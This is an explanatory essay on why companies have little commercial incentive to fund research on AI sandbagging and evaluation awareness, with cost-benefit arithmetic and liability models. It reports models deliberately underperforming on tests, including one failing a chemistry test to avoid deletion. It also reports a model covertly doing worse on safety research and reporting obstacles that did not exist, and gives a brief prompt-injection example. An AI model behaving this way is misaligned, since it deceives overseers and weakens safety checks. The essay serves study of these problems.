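# Why there is little commercial demand for research on AI sandbagging and evaluation awareness

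## Hidden abilities, recognised tests, and what counts as commercial demand

In AI research, sandbagging means scoring below one's real ability on a test for strategic reasons. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested and is not in real use. Both are problems for people who test advanced AI models, because a model that hides an ability, or behaves well only when it recognises a test, can pass a check it should fail. It is unclear whether anyone has a business reason to pay for research that exposes either problem.

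Developers test large models before releasing them, and some of the tests measure how much damage a model could help to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's most capable public model, describes such tests. OpenAI ran automated hacking benchmarks, and its security experts then watched the model attack a web browser and an operating system without hints. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body), ran their own tests. OpenAI concluded from its hacking tests that Astra had reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical.

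Developers base decisions on such findings. While Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that early results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. It later reported that it had restarted a large training run only once new security requirements were in place. At release it added monitoring for all outside use of the model with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. A low score would have spared OpenAI at least part of this, though it introduced some of the new controls because of a security incident, not the test results. *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien's briefing for policymakers, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also tie deployment and safeguards to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a developer sets in advance.

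O'Brien's briefing distinguishes capability evaluations from propensity evaluations. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program or troubleshooting a virology experiment. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when left to choose, such as whether it disables the software that oversees it. Measuring capability takes effort from the tester because a model with a one-line prompt and no tools may fail at something it could do with a debugger, a day of computing time and some extra training. Elicitation means prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out the most a model can do.

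### One low score, several causes

Suppose a developer gives a new model 200 hacking challenges. Each is a program with a known flaw, and the model earns credit by breaking in and retrieving a secret string. The developer decided beforehand that solving 100 would call for tighter safeguards. The model solves 20, so the developer releases it with ordinary ones. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which testers wrongly rate a system with very dangerous hacking ability as medium risk because it underperformed on purpose.

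The simplest explanation of the 20 is that the model cannot do the other 180, even with better prompting or other elicitation. If so, the score is right and the decision is sound.

A test can also miss an ability because the tester did not try hard enough, which is called under-elicitation. OpenAI warns that its own scores are only a lower bound, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out more. The result can depend heavily on the length of the run. In the browser attack, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a browser build that, experts then found, lacked some of the usual protections, and a further 12 hours to break the official release. A tester who stopped after one day would have recorded a failure. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports a commercial case. OpenAI's tests had found that GPT-5 was no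 great advance in hacking, but the model doubled the performance of XBOW's automated break-in tester once XBOW built it into its own platform. XBOW is promoting its own product, so the size of the gain deserves some caution, though it is ordinary for a model to perform better inside a specialised platform.

Refusals can also produce a score of 20. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, and a model that declines 100 challenges will fail all 100 whatever its skill. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80% that the company uses as its warning line. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. That second figure is an upper bound, since the model would surely have got some of those questions wrong, but the counting rule determined whether the model scored above or below the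 baseline. Testers can avoid this problem by using a version of the model without the refusal training, or by switching off the filters around it. OpenAI says that UK AISI ran hacking tests with those filters disabled for this reason.

Cheating can lower a model's score, although most people expect it to raise one, because the effect depends on how the test is marked. UK AISI counts it as cheating when a model pursues a task's goal through an action that is out of scope or expressly forbidden, and every model it tested tried this at least some of the time, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported. ExploitGym, one of the hacking benchmarks that OpenAI used, gives no credit when a model breaks in through some other bug or a shortcut. A model that took a shortcut on 100 of the 200 challenges would therefore get nothing for them, even if it could have done some the proper way. METR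 (2026), a non-profit, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours when it marked cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it allowed them. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement.

*AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The model may hold back, or its developer may make it do so, since either could have an interest in a result that understates what the model can do. The experiments mostly test whether sandbagging is feasible. The researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping up their scores elsewhere. They also trained models to hide particular knowledge unless the prompt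 contained a password, a technique known as password-locking, and found that the models also hid it on questions outside the training set. Models could also aim for a chosen score, and one large model learned to pass for a much weaker one.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on scheming AI, points out that the model in the 2024 paper was following an instruction to answer wrongly. That is a fair objection if the question is whether models choose to sandbag, but it doesn't weaken the case against developers, who write the instructions and do the training. Evidence about a model's own choice has to come from other cases. O'Brien describes a joint exercise by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which the model o3 sat a chemistry test and came across a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then submitted a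 failing set, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The setting was contrived, and one case does not show how often this happens in practice.

Intention is also the only difference between a sandbagging developer and a careless one. Giving the model poor tools because the release date is close is under-elicitation, but doing so to get a low score is sandbagging. An outsider who sees only the test report cannot tell which happened.

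The score also does little to distinguish sandbagging from honest failure. As *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, measuring sandbagging requires comparing a model's performance with its true capability, which may itself be unknown. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tests a method that psychologists use to detect feigned memory loss. On a multiple-choice test, someone who does not know the answers will score at chance, whereas scoring below chance takes knowledge. The method did not work on the small models in that study because, when told to underperform, they drifted towards favoured answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats that drift as a possible signature of sandbagging (one model put well over half of its answers on options E and F), but notes that a cleverer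 sandbagger could imitate an honest spread of answers. The hacking test has no chance level to fall below, and a challenge counts as zero whether the model failed it deliberately or could not solve it.

Researchers can verify a hidden ability when they hid it themselves. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built sandbagging models for another team to find. Each of these models had to do at least ten percentage points better on some task when given its password, which proved that the ability was hidden and not lost. The developer in the example has no password to try. It could read the model's written reasoning, which sometimes reveals sandbagging, but OpenAI says it would be difficult to tell deliberate failure from inability using only a model's actions.

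### Recognising a test without acting on it

Evaluation awareness is distinct from sandbagging, although people often mention them together. It means that a model recognises it is being tested, which it can do without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for it in the internal activations and written output of six openly available models. A simple measurement of the activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversation in all six. The written output rarely mentioned a test, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted when it would.

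A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The hacking model could note that the challenge looks artificial and still try its hardest, solving 20. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor offers some indirect support for treating recognition and conduct separately. Astra's reasoning mentioned tests more often, and Astra committed 53% fewer serious breaches of its instructions in simulated office work. The gap was about 57% in cases where neither model's reasoning showed any sign of noticing a test, so spoken awareness does not seem to explain the improvement, though awareness that neither model put into words might. Recognition does matter in other cases, however. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), of Apollo Research and OpenAI, say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results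 of tests of conduct.

A model's belief that it is being tested can also make it look more dangerous than it is. In a simulated exercise, UK AISI saw Astra attack outside software suppliers that were not part of its assignment, while its reasoning often raised the possibility that the scenario was fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test overstates the danger. UK AISI did not yet know how far the belief had affected Astra's actions. Test-dependent behaviour is the broader term for any difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, whatever its direction or cause.

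Sandbagging can also occur without evaluation awareness. If the developer password-locks the hacking model, it fails whenever the password is absent, whether an examiner or a customer is using it. The strategy is entirely the developer's, so a method that detects evaluation awareness could work perfectly and still miss the 20 that a developer arranged. A method that recovers hidden abilities could miss a model that behaves well only under observation, so someone who pays for one kind of research does not automatically get the other.

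### Who counts as a buyer

Commercial demand for this research means that customers, or developers using their product budgets, will pay for it because the result raises revenue or cuts their own losses. This excludes losses that fall only on others. Suppose the hacking model could really solve 150 challenges and a criminal uses it against a hospital. The loss is large, but it gives the developer a commercial reason to investigate only to the extent that the developer bears it.

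Spending alone is therefore poor evidence of demand. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that corporate research on AI risk concentrates on alignment and testing before release, so companies are funding related work. They may do so because their staff believe in it, because it improves their standing with governments and recruits, or because a law requires it, and none of these is commercial demand in the sense above. These motives can mix with commercial ones. The post *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that safer models are often more useful and so good for business, which is a commercial motive. It also suggests that laboratories with a head start in safety would gain market share if regulation tightened. That advantage would show up in sales too, but it exists only because of the expected law, so it belongs with legal duty. Reputation counts as commercial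 demand when a buyer picks a model because of a published test result, since the buyer is then paying for the research, but not when it only improves a company's standing with officials.

A useful check for commercial demand is whether the payer would still fund the research without legal, reputational or moral reasons to do so. Nobody can test this directly, and companies do not sort research by motive in their accounts, so the evidence on demand must be indirect.

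XBOW is close to a clear example of commercial demand for uncovering hidden abilities. It had a business reason to improve GPT-5's hacking performance, and by its own account it succeeded. But it didn't need to know why OpenAI's tests had shown less ability, and it would have benefited just as much whether the cause was sandbagging, poor tools or bad luck. There is real demand for elicitation, which may uncover withheld capabilities, but this is different from demand for knowing that a safety test gave the wrong result.

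With these terms in place, the claim under examination runs as follows.

1. Customers gain little from research that exposes sandbagging or evaluation awareness, so they will pay little for it.
2. A developer's product teams gain little from it either, so it will not come out of their budgets.
3. The developer may even lose by it, because a newly discovered danger can bring delay, costly safeguards and limits on sale.
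4. So if such research is to happen on the scale that public safety calls for, someone else must pay for it, or oblige the developer to.

One objection to premises 1 and 2 is that customers pay for usefulness, and an AI that underperforms on purpose is less useful, as Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* points out. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes holding back on tests of dangerous ability from holding back on work such as security review, where a model might report the easy flaws and conceal the hard ones. A company that relies on that review loses something it paid for, but it loses nothing, or nothing it will notice, when the same model deliberately fails a hacking test. The objection therefore has force to the extent that methods bought to catch the workplace failure also catch the test failure, which is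 an empirical question.

The three premises are also not enough to establish 4. A developer that gains nothing commercially could still pay for such tests out of conviction, and some developers evidently do pay for them from mixed motives. The conclusion follows only if this funding falls well short of what the research needs, or stops when a competitor is about to release first.

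## What finding out is worth to a developer, and to everyone else

Developers will fund less of this research than the public needs if they expect to lose money from it. The private value of finding out is what a developer expects to gain or lose by discovering that a model has a hidden ability or behaves differently when tested. A small formula shows how that value can be negative even when the discovery would be worth a great deal to everyone else.

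Take a model that is nearly ready for release, and a research project that might show whether its test results are misleading. The formula needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the model is hiding something.
- d is how much the project raises the chance of finding it.
- B is what the developer gains from the discovery, for example by selling an ability it did not know it had.
- C is the cost that the discovery triggers, such as delay, extra safeguards or limits on sale.
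- k is the cost of the research.
- E is the harm to other people that the discovery avoids.

The developer pays k whatever happens, but B and C arise only if there is something to find and the project finds it. So:

Private value = p × d × (B − C) − k

Social value = p × d × (B + E − C) − k

The two formulas differ only in E. The social formula also counts all of C as a loss to society, which probably overstates the loss. If a delayed launch sends customers to a rival's equally good model, the developer loses the sales but the customers still get their software.

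### A search that costs the developer $6m and gains society $44m

The figures here are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Let p be 0.1 and d be 0.5, so the project has a one in twenty chance of finding something that would otherwise stay hidden. Let B be $20m, C $100m, E $1,000m and k $2m.

Private value = 0.1 × 0.5 × ($20m − $100m) − $2m = −$6m

Social value = 0.1 × 0.5 × ($20m + $1,000m − $100m) − $2m = $44m

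The developer's $6m loss has two parts. The research costs $2m and the developer's expected gain from B is only $1m, so it would lose $1m even if a discovery triggered no costs. This is the weak demand described in premises 1 and 2. The expected cost of C, described in premise 3, adds another $5m.

This affects which remedies would work. A $2m grant would cover the research but leave the developer $4m worse off than if it had turned the money down. Abolishing C instead would still leave it $1m down, and would presumably abolish the safeguards that prevent the harm. For the search to pay on commercial grounds alone, B would have to exceed $140m, seven times the assumed figure. The search would also pay if the developer were made to bear more than $120m of E, or 12% of the harm.

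As long as C is larger than B, a better detection method leaves the developer worse off. Each extra 0.1 on d costs the developer $0.8m and gains society $9.2m. A higher p has the same effect. If the developer has reason to think the chance of a hidden ability is 0.5 rather than 0.1, its expected loss from looking grows to $22m, while the social value rises to $228m. On these figures, a developer has less incentive to look the more it suspects a hidden ability.

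In practice, d depends on where testers put their effort. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models how likely a set of tests is to detect that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold. In one illustration, the threshold is at level 5 on a ten-point scale, and testing thins out above level 6. With light testing below level 6, evaluators have a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether. Tests four times as sensitive cut this to about 10%, a drop of about 30 percentage points, which would be a d of 0.3 in the formula above. The paper also notes that tests may lose sensitivity at high danger levels if systems have an incentive to underperform there, so d could be hardest to raise where E is largest.

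If E were below $120m, the project would cost society more than it saved, and refusing to fund it would be right for everyone. E also counts only if somebody acts on the discovery and the safeguards work. So the claim that the market underprovides this research depends on the harm being large, and a developer's accounts don't show whether it is.

### Reversing the burden of proof

In the example so far, the developer has to pay C only if someone finds the hidden ability. If it instead had to pay C unless an accepted test showed the ability to be absent, finding the ability would cost it nothing extra, because it would have to pay for the safeguards anyway. Research would then give the developer a way to avoid C in the nine cases out of ten where there is nothing to find.

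Suppose the research raises the chance of acceptance by 0.4 when the ability is absent. The developer still expects $1m from B and still pays k:

Private value = 0.9 × 0.4 × $100m + $1m − $2m = $35m

The same project has gone from a $6m loss to a $35m gain, although neither the model nor the research has changed.

The developer, however, is paying for a test that somebody accepts, and such a test need not be accurate. A lenient test might clear every model, dangerous or not, and also have a 0.4 chance of acceptance. It never discovers anything, so the developer forgoes B but can escape C in all ten cases. The lenient test is therefore worth 0.4 × $100m − $2m = $38m to the developer, $3m more than the honest test. Society does much worse, because the lenient test lifts the safeguards from a dangerous model 4% of the time, which causes $40m in expected harm and makes its social value −$2m.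 A reversed burden therefore creates demand for good research only if whoever accepts the tests can tell a good one from a lenient one.

It also imposes safeguards on harmless models. If no test would be accepted without the research, every developer starts by paying $100m for safeguards, which equals the expected harm avoided (0.1 × $1,000m). Society therefore breaks even before anyone does any research, and the honest test then adds $35m. That is less than the $44m from a voluntary search, but no developer would carry one out. If E were $100m instead of $1,000m, the blanket safeguards would cost ten times the harm they avoided, and society would be $55m worse off even with the honest test.

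Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) reach a similar result in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, using a fuller model. AI is among the technologies they have in mind. A firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market, and can fine the firm only with proof of harm. If the expected harm is small enough for the regulator to allow the product when in doubt, evidence of harm can only lead to fines, so the firm does not investigate. No combination of fines, bans and regulatory budgets in the model changes that. If the expected harm is large and the regulator can ban the product without proof, the firm may investigate to avoid the ban, as long as the fines leave it some profit.

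When the firm can earn nothing without evidence, it may even investigate too much, because it ignores the possibility that the regulator could have found out more cheaply. In a numerical example where the product is worth 2 in total, Figueroa and colleagues find that inducing the firm to investigate becomes worthwhile only when the expected harm reaches about 1.65. At somewhat lower levels, an ideal planner would still want the firm to investigate, but inducing it to would distort the regulator's decisions too much. Their model applies best to products that are hard to modify once the harm is known. An AI developer can often retrain its model or put filters around it, which would reduce C and make a search less unattractive. In the model, every finding also becomes public automatically, whereas a real developer might keep one to itself.

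### Why the makers of ordinary products often want to know

The economics of product safety gives some reason to think premise 3 is too pessimistic. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do to buyers. Buyers know the average risk but not the risk of a particular product. Without liability, the information has some value to a firm, before subtracting the cost of research, even if the law requires the firm to publish what it learns.

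An invented example shows why. A firm sells a gadget that costs nothing to make. If the gadget were harmless, nobody would buy it at $100, and each dollar off the price would bring in one more buyer. The expected harm per gadget is either $0 or $40, with equal probability. If the firm does not investigate, buyers expect $20 of harm and will pay $20 less. The firm then earns the most by charging $40, selling 40 gadgets for $1,600.

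Now suppose the firm investigates and has to publish what it finds. If the gadget is harmless, the firm charges $50, sells 50 and earns $2,500. If the gadget is harmful, the firm charges $30, sells 30 and earns $900. The average is $1,700, so finding out is worth $100. If the firm had kept selling 40 gadgets, charging $60 if they were harmless and $20 if they were harmful, its average income would have stayed at $1,600. The extra $100 comes from selling more gadgets when they are harmless and fewer when they are harmful. Polinsky and Shavell prove the general result in the same way.

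But the incentive is usually too weak. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, as it does here, they show that the information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society, because the firm cannot charge buyers for everything they gain. They also construct a case where it is worth more to the firm than to society. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar problem in AI supply chains. In the paper, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The businesses suffer from the AI's mistakes, and the provider benefits from fixing them only through the access fees it can negotiate. The provider may therefore invest too little, even though the businesses themselves tend to invest more than would maximise their joint profit. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors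 and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the paper helps to explain a small B but has little bearing on E.

### Silence and strict liability

Firms learn more when they may keep quiet about what they find. Suppose 40 of 100 gadget makers investigate. Twenty get good news and publish it, and the 20 with bad news say nothing. Buyers cannot distinguish those 20 from the 60 that never looked, so they assume the average harm among the 80 silent firms, which is $25, and each silent firm earns about $1,406. A firm that investigates has an even chance of earning $2,500 and otherwise earns the same $1,406 as if it had not looked. Finding out is therefore worth about $547, compared with $100 when publication is compulsory.

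The drawback of this extra research is that people unknowingly buy 20 harmful products. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, because a duty to disclose makes better use of the information firms have but can also lead firms to gather less of it.

The disclosure rule stops mattering under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers know they will be compensated, so they don't need to know the risk. The firm does, because the harm is now one of its costs, and knowing its costs helps it set a better price. In the gadget example, the information is worth $100 whether or not the firm must publish it. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports a stronger result from earlier work by Shavell and by Kaplow and Shavell: strict liability leads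 firms to acquire the socially optimal amount of information about the risks they create.

Two papers cast doubt on that result. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can give information a negative value for a firm. An uninformed firm can insure at an average price, whereas one that investigates may learn that it belongs in the expensive category. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, finds that strict liability can lead a seller to test too much in secret, so that it can drop or fix a harmful product before the public notices, or to test too little, so that there is no bad result for a whistle-blower to leak.

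### What a threshold and an outside victim change

In the gadget example, bad news lowers the firm's income, but good news raises it by more. A capability threshold can reverse this. Suppose the firm must pay a $400 penalty if it finds that its gadget is harmful, and nothing if it never finds out. Investigating now has an even chance of triggering the penalty, which costs the firm $200 on average, while the information is still worth only $100. The firm is $100 better off not investigating, even before paying for research. Any penalty above $200 makes investigating a net loss.

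A penalty discourages research only to the extent that it depends on the firm finding the problem. If the firm owed $400 for every harmful gadget design, including those it didn't know about, it would pay the same on average whether it looked or not, and finding out would be worth $100 again. An AI developer faces something closer to a penalty for finding out if it must add stronger safeguards only after a test has shown a dangerous ability. How much that finding costs the developer in practice depends on what it has promised to do.

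It also matters who gets hurt. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, buyers bear the harm themselves, so they pay less for a product they believe to be dangerous, and the risk reduces the firm's revenue. Buyers don't demand this discount for harm to people outside the transaction, which economists call an external cost. If the gadget injures only passers-by and the firm faces no liability, buyers treat it as harmless. The firm earns $2,500 whether or not the gadget is dangerous, so finding out is worth nothing to it, and even a small threshold penalty makes ignorance the better choice.

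| Who bears the harm, and the rule | Value to the firm of finding out, before research costs |
|---|---|
| Buyers; the firm must publish | $100 |
| Buyers; the firm may stay silent (40 in 100 firms look) | about $547 |
| The firm, under strict liability | $100 |
| Buyers; the firm must publish and pays $400 if it finds harm | −$100 |
| Outsiders; no liability | $0 |
| Outsiders; no liability, but the firm pays $400 if it finds harm | −$200 |

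*All figures come from the invented gadget example.*

A model that can break into computers is mostly a danger to outsiders, such as a hospital that a criminal uses it to attack. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, gives an example in which moderate precautions cost 3 and reduce expected accident losses from 15 to 10. Society gains 2 overall, but a party that does not have to pay for accidents will spend nothing on preventing them. Research into hidden abilities is this kind of precaution when the victims are strangers to the developer.

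Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies better to a model that holds back on security reviews, since there the harm falls on the buyer.

### Methods that rivals can use

A developer that pays for research also has to consider what its competitors get out of it. Suppose five developers face the same problem, a discovery costs none of them anything, and all can use a method once one of them publishes it. With the figures from the first example, the method costs $2m to develop and each developer expects to gain $1m from it, or $5m between them. Together they should pay for it, but no developer will do so alone, since it would spend $2m to gain $1m, and each would prefer another to go first. Restoring C and E makes the gap between the collective and individual return much wider. If all five use the published method, it is worth 5 × $46m − $2m = $228m to society, while the developer that funded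 it still loses $6m.

Shared funding, the usual answer to a shared benefit, doesn't work on the original figures, because each developer expects to lose $4m by using the method even if the method is free. It would work if C were zero. A published method might also let outsiders test a developer's models without its help. That could deter a developer from publishing, though one confident in its own models might welcome a test that its rivals would fail.

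Polinsky and Shavell avoid the problem by assuming that every firm makes a different product, so one firm's findings do not affect another. Figueroa and colleagues include rivals, in a case where having evidence about harm is profitable. In their model, a firm without competitors devotes 47.5% of its resources to investigating, which gives it a 47.5% chance of revealing the harm. When two firms compete and the one that invests more in development is very likely to win the market, neither investigates. When luck has more influence on who wins, each firm devotes only about 29% of its resources to investigating, but the chance that at least one of them reveals the harm is about 50%, slightly higher than with a monopolist.

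A developer can keep more of the benefit by not sharing its methods, and it may have a legitimate reason to keep them secret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) classes some work on assessing dangerous abilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. These methods are also the most likely to have a commercial use, as XBOW's success with GPT-5 suggests. A developer that keeps them private can use them to improve its own products, but outside testers cannot use them to check its results.

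## Who would pay to find a withheld capability

A company that pays for an AI model usually wants a task done, such as summarising a contract or fixing a program. If the model does the company's tasks but has another ability that it never shows, the company has no loss it can identify. This is the main argument for premise 1, that customers will pay little for research that exposes sandbagging.

Plenty of companies want a model that can hack, even if a law firm has no use for one that can help make a pathogen, so the weakest explanation is that customers do not want dangerous abilities. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists cybersecurity among the fields in which the model leads and advertises a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI would hardly advertise that score if customers were indifferent to it. Security teams use the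 same skill to find their own weaknesses, which is why XBOW could build a business on it.

A better argument is that safeguards would keep customers from using such abilities anyway. OpenAI switched off its production safeguards to measure Astra's hacking. Without them, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An ordinary customer gets the model with the safeguards on and may never see that performance.

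But if Astra had hidden its hacking ability in the tests, OpenAI might have released it with lighter filters, and both paying customers and criminals could then have used that ability. Safeguards can be relied on to block an ability only if someone has already found it. The public therefore has a reason to want a search for hidden abilities, but most customers still don't, because the harm from a hidden hacking ability falls mainly on other people.

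Even a customer who would value an ability has trouble telling whether a model lacks it or is withholding it. Suppose a software firm tests two models on a set of 100 known flaws. Model A finds 70 and Model B finds 60, though B could find 90 if it weren't holding back. The firm buys A. B at full strength would have served it better, but the trial results don't show that, and even a firm that suspected B was holding back would find it cheaper to buy A than to pay for an investigation. B's developer has a motive to find out why it lost the sale, but it will probably conclude that B needs more training.

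### Why customers pay for jailbreak tests

Customers behave differently when they bear the loss. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its rules, and a prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads. For example, an insurer might use a model to sort incoming claims, and one email might include a line in white text telling the model to forward other policyholders' files. If the model follows the instruction, the insurer has leaked private data and has to deal with the consequences.

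*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* notes that the protections in a developer's own chat application may be missing when another business builds on the model directly. Safety then becomes that business's responsibility, so other companies offer tools to help with it. There is little published research on how widely businesses use such protections or how well they work, so the size of the market for these tools is hard to judge.

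The insurer can also check what it is buying. A tester sends the insurer's system 500 hostile emails, and 40 of them get it to send out files. The insurer adds a filter, the tester sends 500 new emails, and four succeed. The insurer can see whether files went out, but a sandbagging test gives no such clear result because a deliberate failure looks much like an honest one.

The insurer can also fix the problem itself by adding a filter or denying the model access to the files. But recovering a withheld ability generally takes further training, which a customer that rents access to a closed model may be unable to do. That customer could find out that its model was sandbagging and still only be able to complain or leave.

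### Paid work that the buyer cannot check

The argument that customers won't pay to find a withheld capability is weaker when a model holds back on work they have bought, such as a security review that leaves out the hard flaws. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the person or weaker model checking such work usually has no list of correct answers to compare it with. Much research and complex programming has the same problem. In principle, the developer loses money, because a model that also reported the hard flaws would be worth more to customers.

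*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on a case of this kind in real use. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when they gave Astra safety research to do, it added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had created itself. In most of these sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's automated monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

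OpenAI then built a test of matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was presented as safety research, and about 16% otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both.

Astra could do more than it did, but this may not be sandbagging, which requires a strategy. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said the company had no evidence that Astra had one. He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra judged the tasks suspect and held back instead of refusing openly. Some of the results fit his explanation. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, and the gap shrank substantially only when OpenAI removed every run in which the model's reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt. In employees' daily work, Astra's reasoning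 stated a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests.

OpenAI both sold and used the model in this case. According to Mowshowitz, the problem came to light because researchers' own work suffered. One project was stuck for days with Astra and then went quickly with another model. OpenAI could then read Astra's reasoning, build a matched test and compare Astra with its predecessor. An outside customer would probably have stopped after switching models. It might not even have noticed a problem, since a model that completes 16% of the items also looks like a failure. A team using Astra to make models more capable would have seen the better of the two figures, so it had less reason to complain than the safety researchers.

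The developer's income is also safer because customers cannot check the work. Suppose a security review that finds the hard flaws is worth $50,000 to a customer, and one that finds only the easy flaws is worth $30,000. A customer who believes it is getting the better review may pay $50,000 for the worse one. The developer loses the extra $20,000 only when somebody can measure the shortfall, perhaps because a rival's model or an attacker finds flaws that the developer's model missed.

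Training does not necessarily correct the problem either. *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag*, an Anthropic study of models that are now old, found that the scoring models Anthropic used in product training penalised research work in which a model held back only by coincidence. It also found that a developer relying on such work might not know it was being sabotaged.

### Recovering an ability without detecting that it was hidden

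Two experiments suggest that recovering a withheld ability may be easier than proving that a model was withholding it. This matters for demand because a product team wants the ability and may not care about the proof.

The first is the contest between model builders and testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, run by researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI, and Anthropic. In the main game, two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks, while Oak held back only on hacking challenges. The builders gave two of the other three models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages halfway through an answer, to make them look suspicious.

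The testing team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It rated each of the three honest models as more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and said Cedar was the only model fit to release.

The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test they tried, they trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single correct solution written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached when given its secret password. The testers now identified Cedar as a sandbagger and cleared one of the honest models, but they dropped their earlier, correct suspicion of Oak, so they finished with two right out of five. They had run out of time to train Oak on the hacking challenges. A later analysis showed that training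 Oak on one demonstration would have raised its score on those challenges by about 35 percentage points, which the researchers believe would have been enough to identify it.

But honest models can also improve. One gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions after the same treatment, and the testers mistook the gain for sandbagging. Prompts did no better, since even apparently unrelated ones sometimes raised an honest model's score as much as a sandbagger's. A higher score shows that the earlier test understated the model's ability, but the cause could be ordinary under-elicitation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers train the suspected underperformance away for now, and leaves reliable detection to further research.

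The practice game and the main game included only ten models in total, too few to estimate error rates, and the builders had trained their models to fool the testers. A model that had to work out its own strategy in writing might be easier to catch, but one with its own reasons to hold back might resist training better than a password-locked model.

The second experiment is closer to paid work because the people recovering the ability had only weaker models to help them. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes this 2026 study by Ryd and co-authors from the MATS research programme, Redwood Research, the University of Oxford and Anthropic. One team trained an openly available OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to give plausible wrong answers when instructed to, which it did in up to 90% of cases. This team knew how the other team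 would train the model and could prepare for it. The other team tried to recover the model's true ability in olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems. It had ten answers known to be correct and two models as supervisors, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the very weak Llama 3.1-8B.

The researchers compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a supervisor rewards the ones it judges good.

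| Training | Share of true performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Imitating the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| Imitating the very weak supervisor's answers | down to 40% in mathematics |
| Imitating the ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | almost always failed |
| Imitating a supervisor's answers, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with the very weak supervisor |

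*Figures for Ryd and co-authors' experiment, as reported by The Decoder.*

Reinforcement learning failed in two ways. When a weak supervisor gave the rewards, the model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor rated highly, so its rewards rose but its accuracy did not. When the rewards came from the ten verified answers, the model kept giving wrong answers, so there were no correct ones to reward. Training the model to imitate examples, even poor ones, got it to attempt the questions properly, and reinforcement learning could then reinforce its correct answers.

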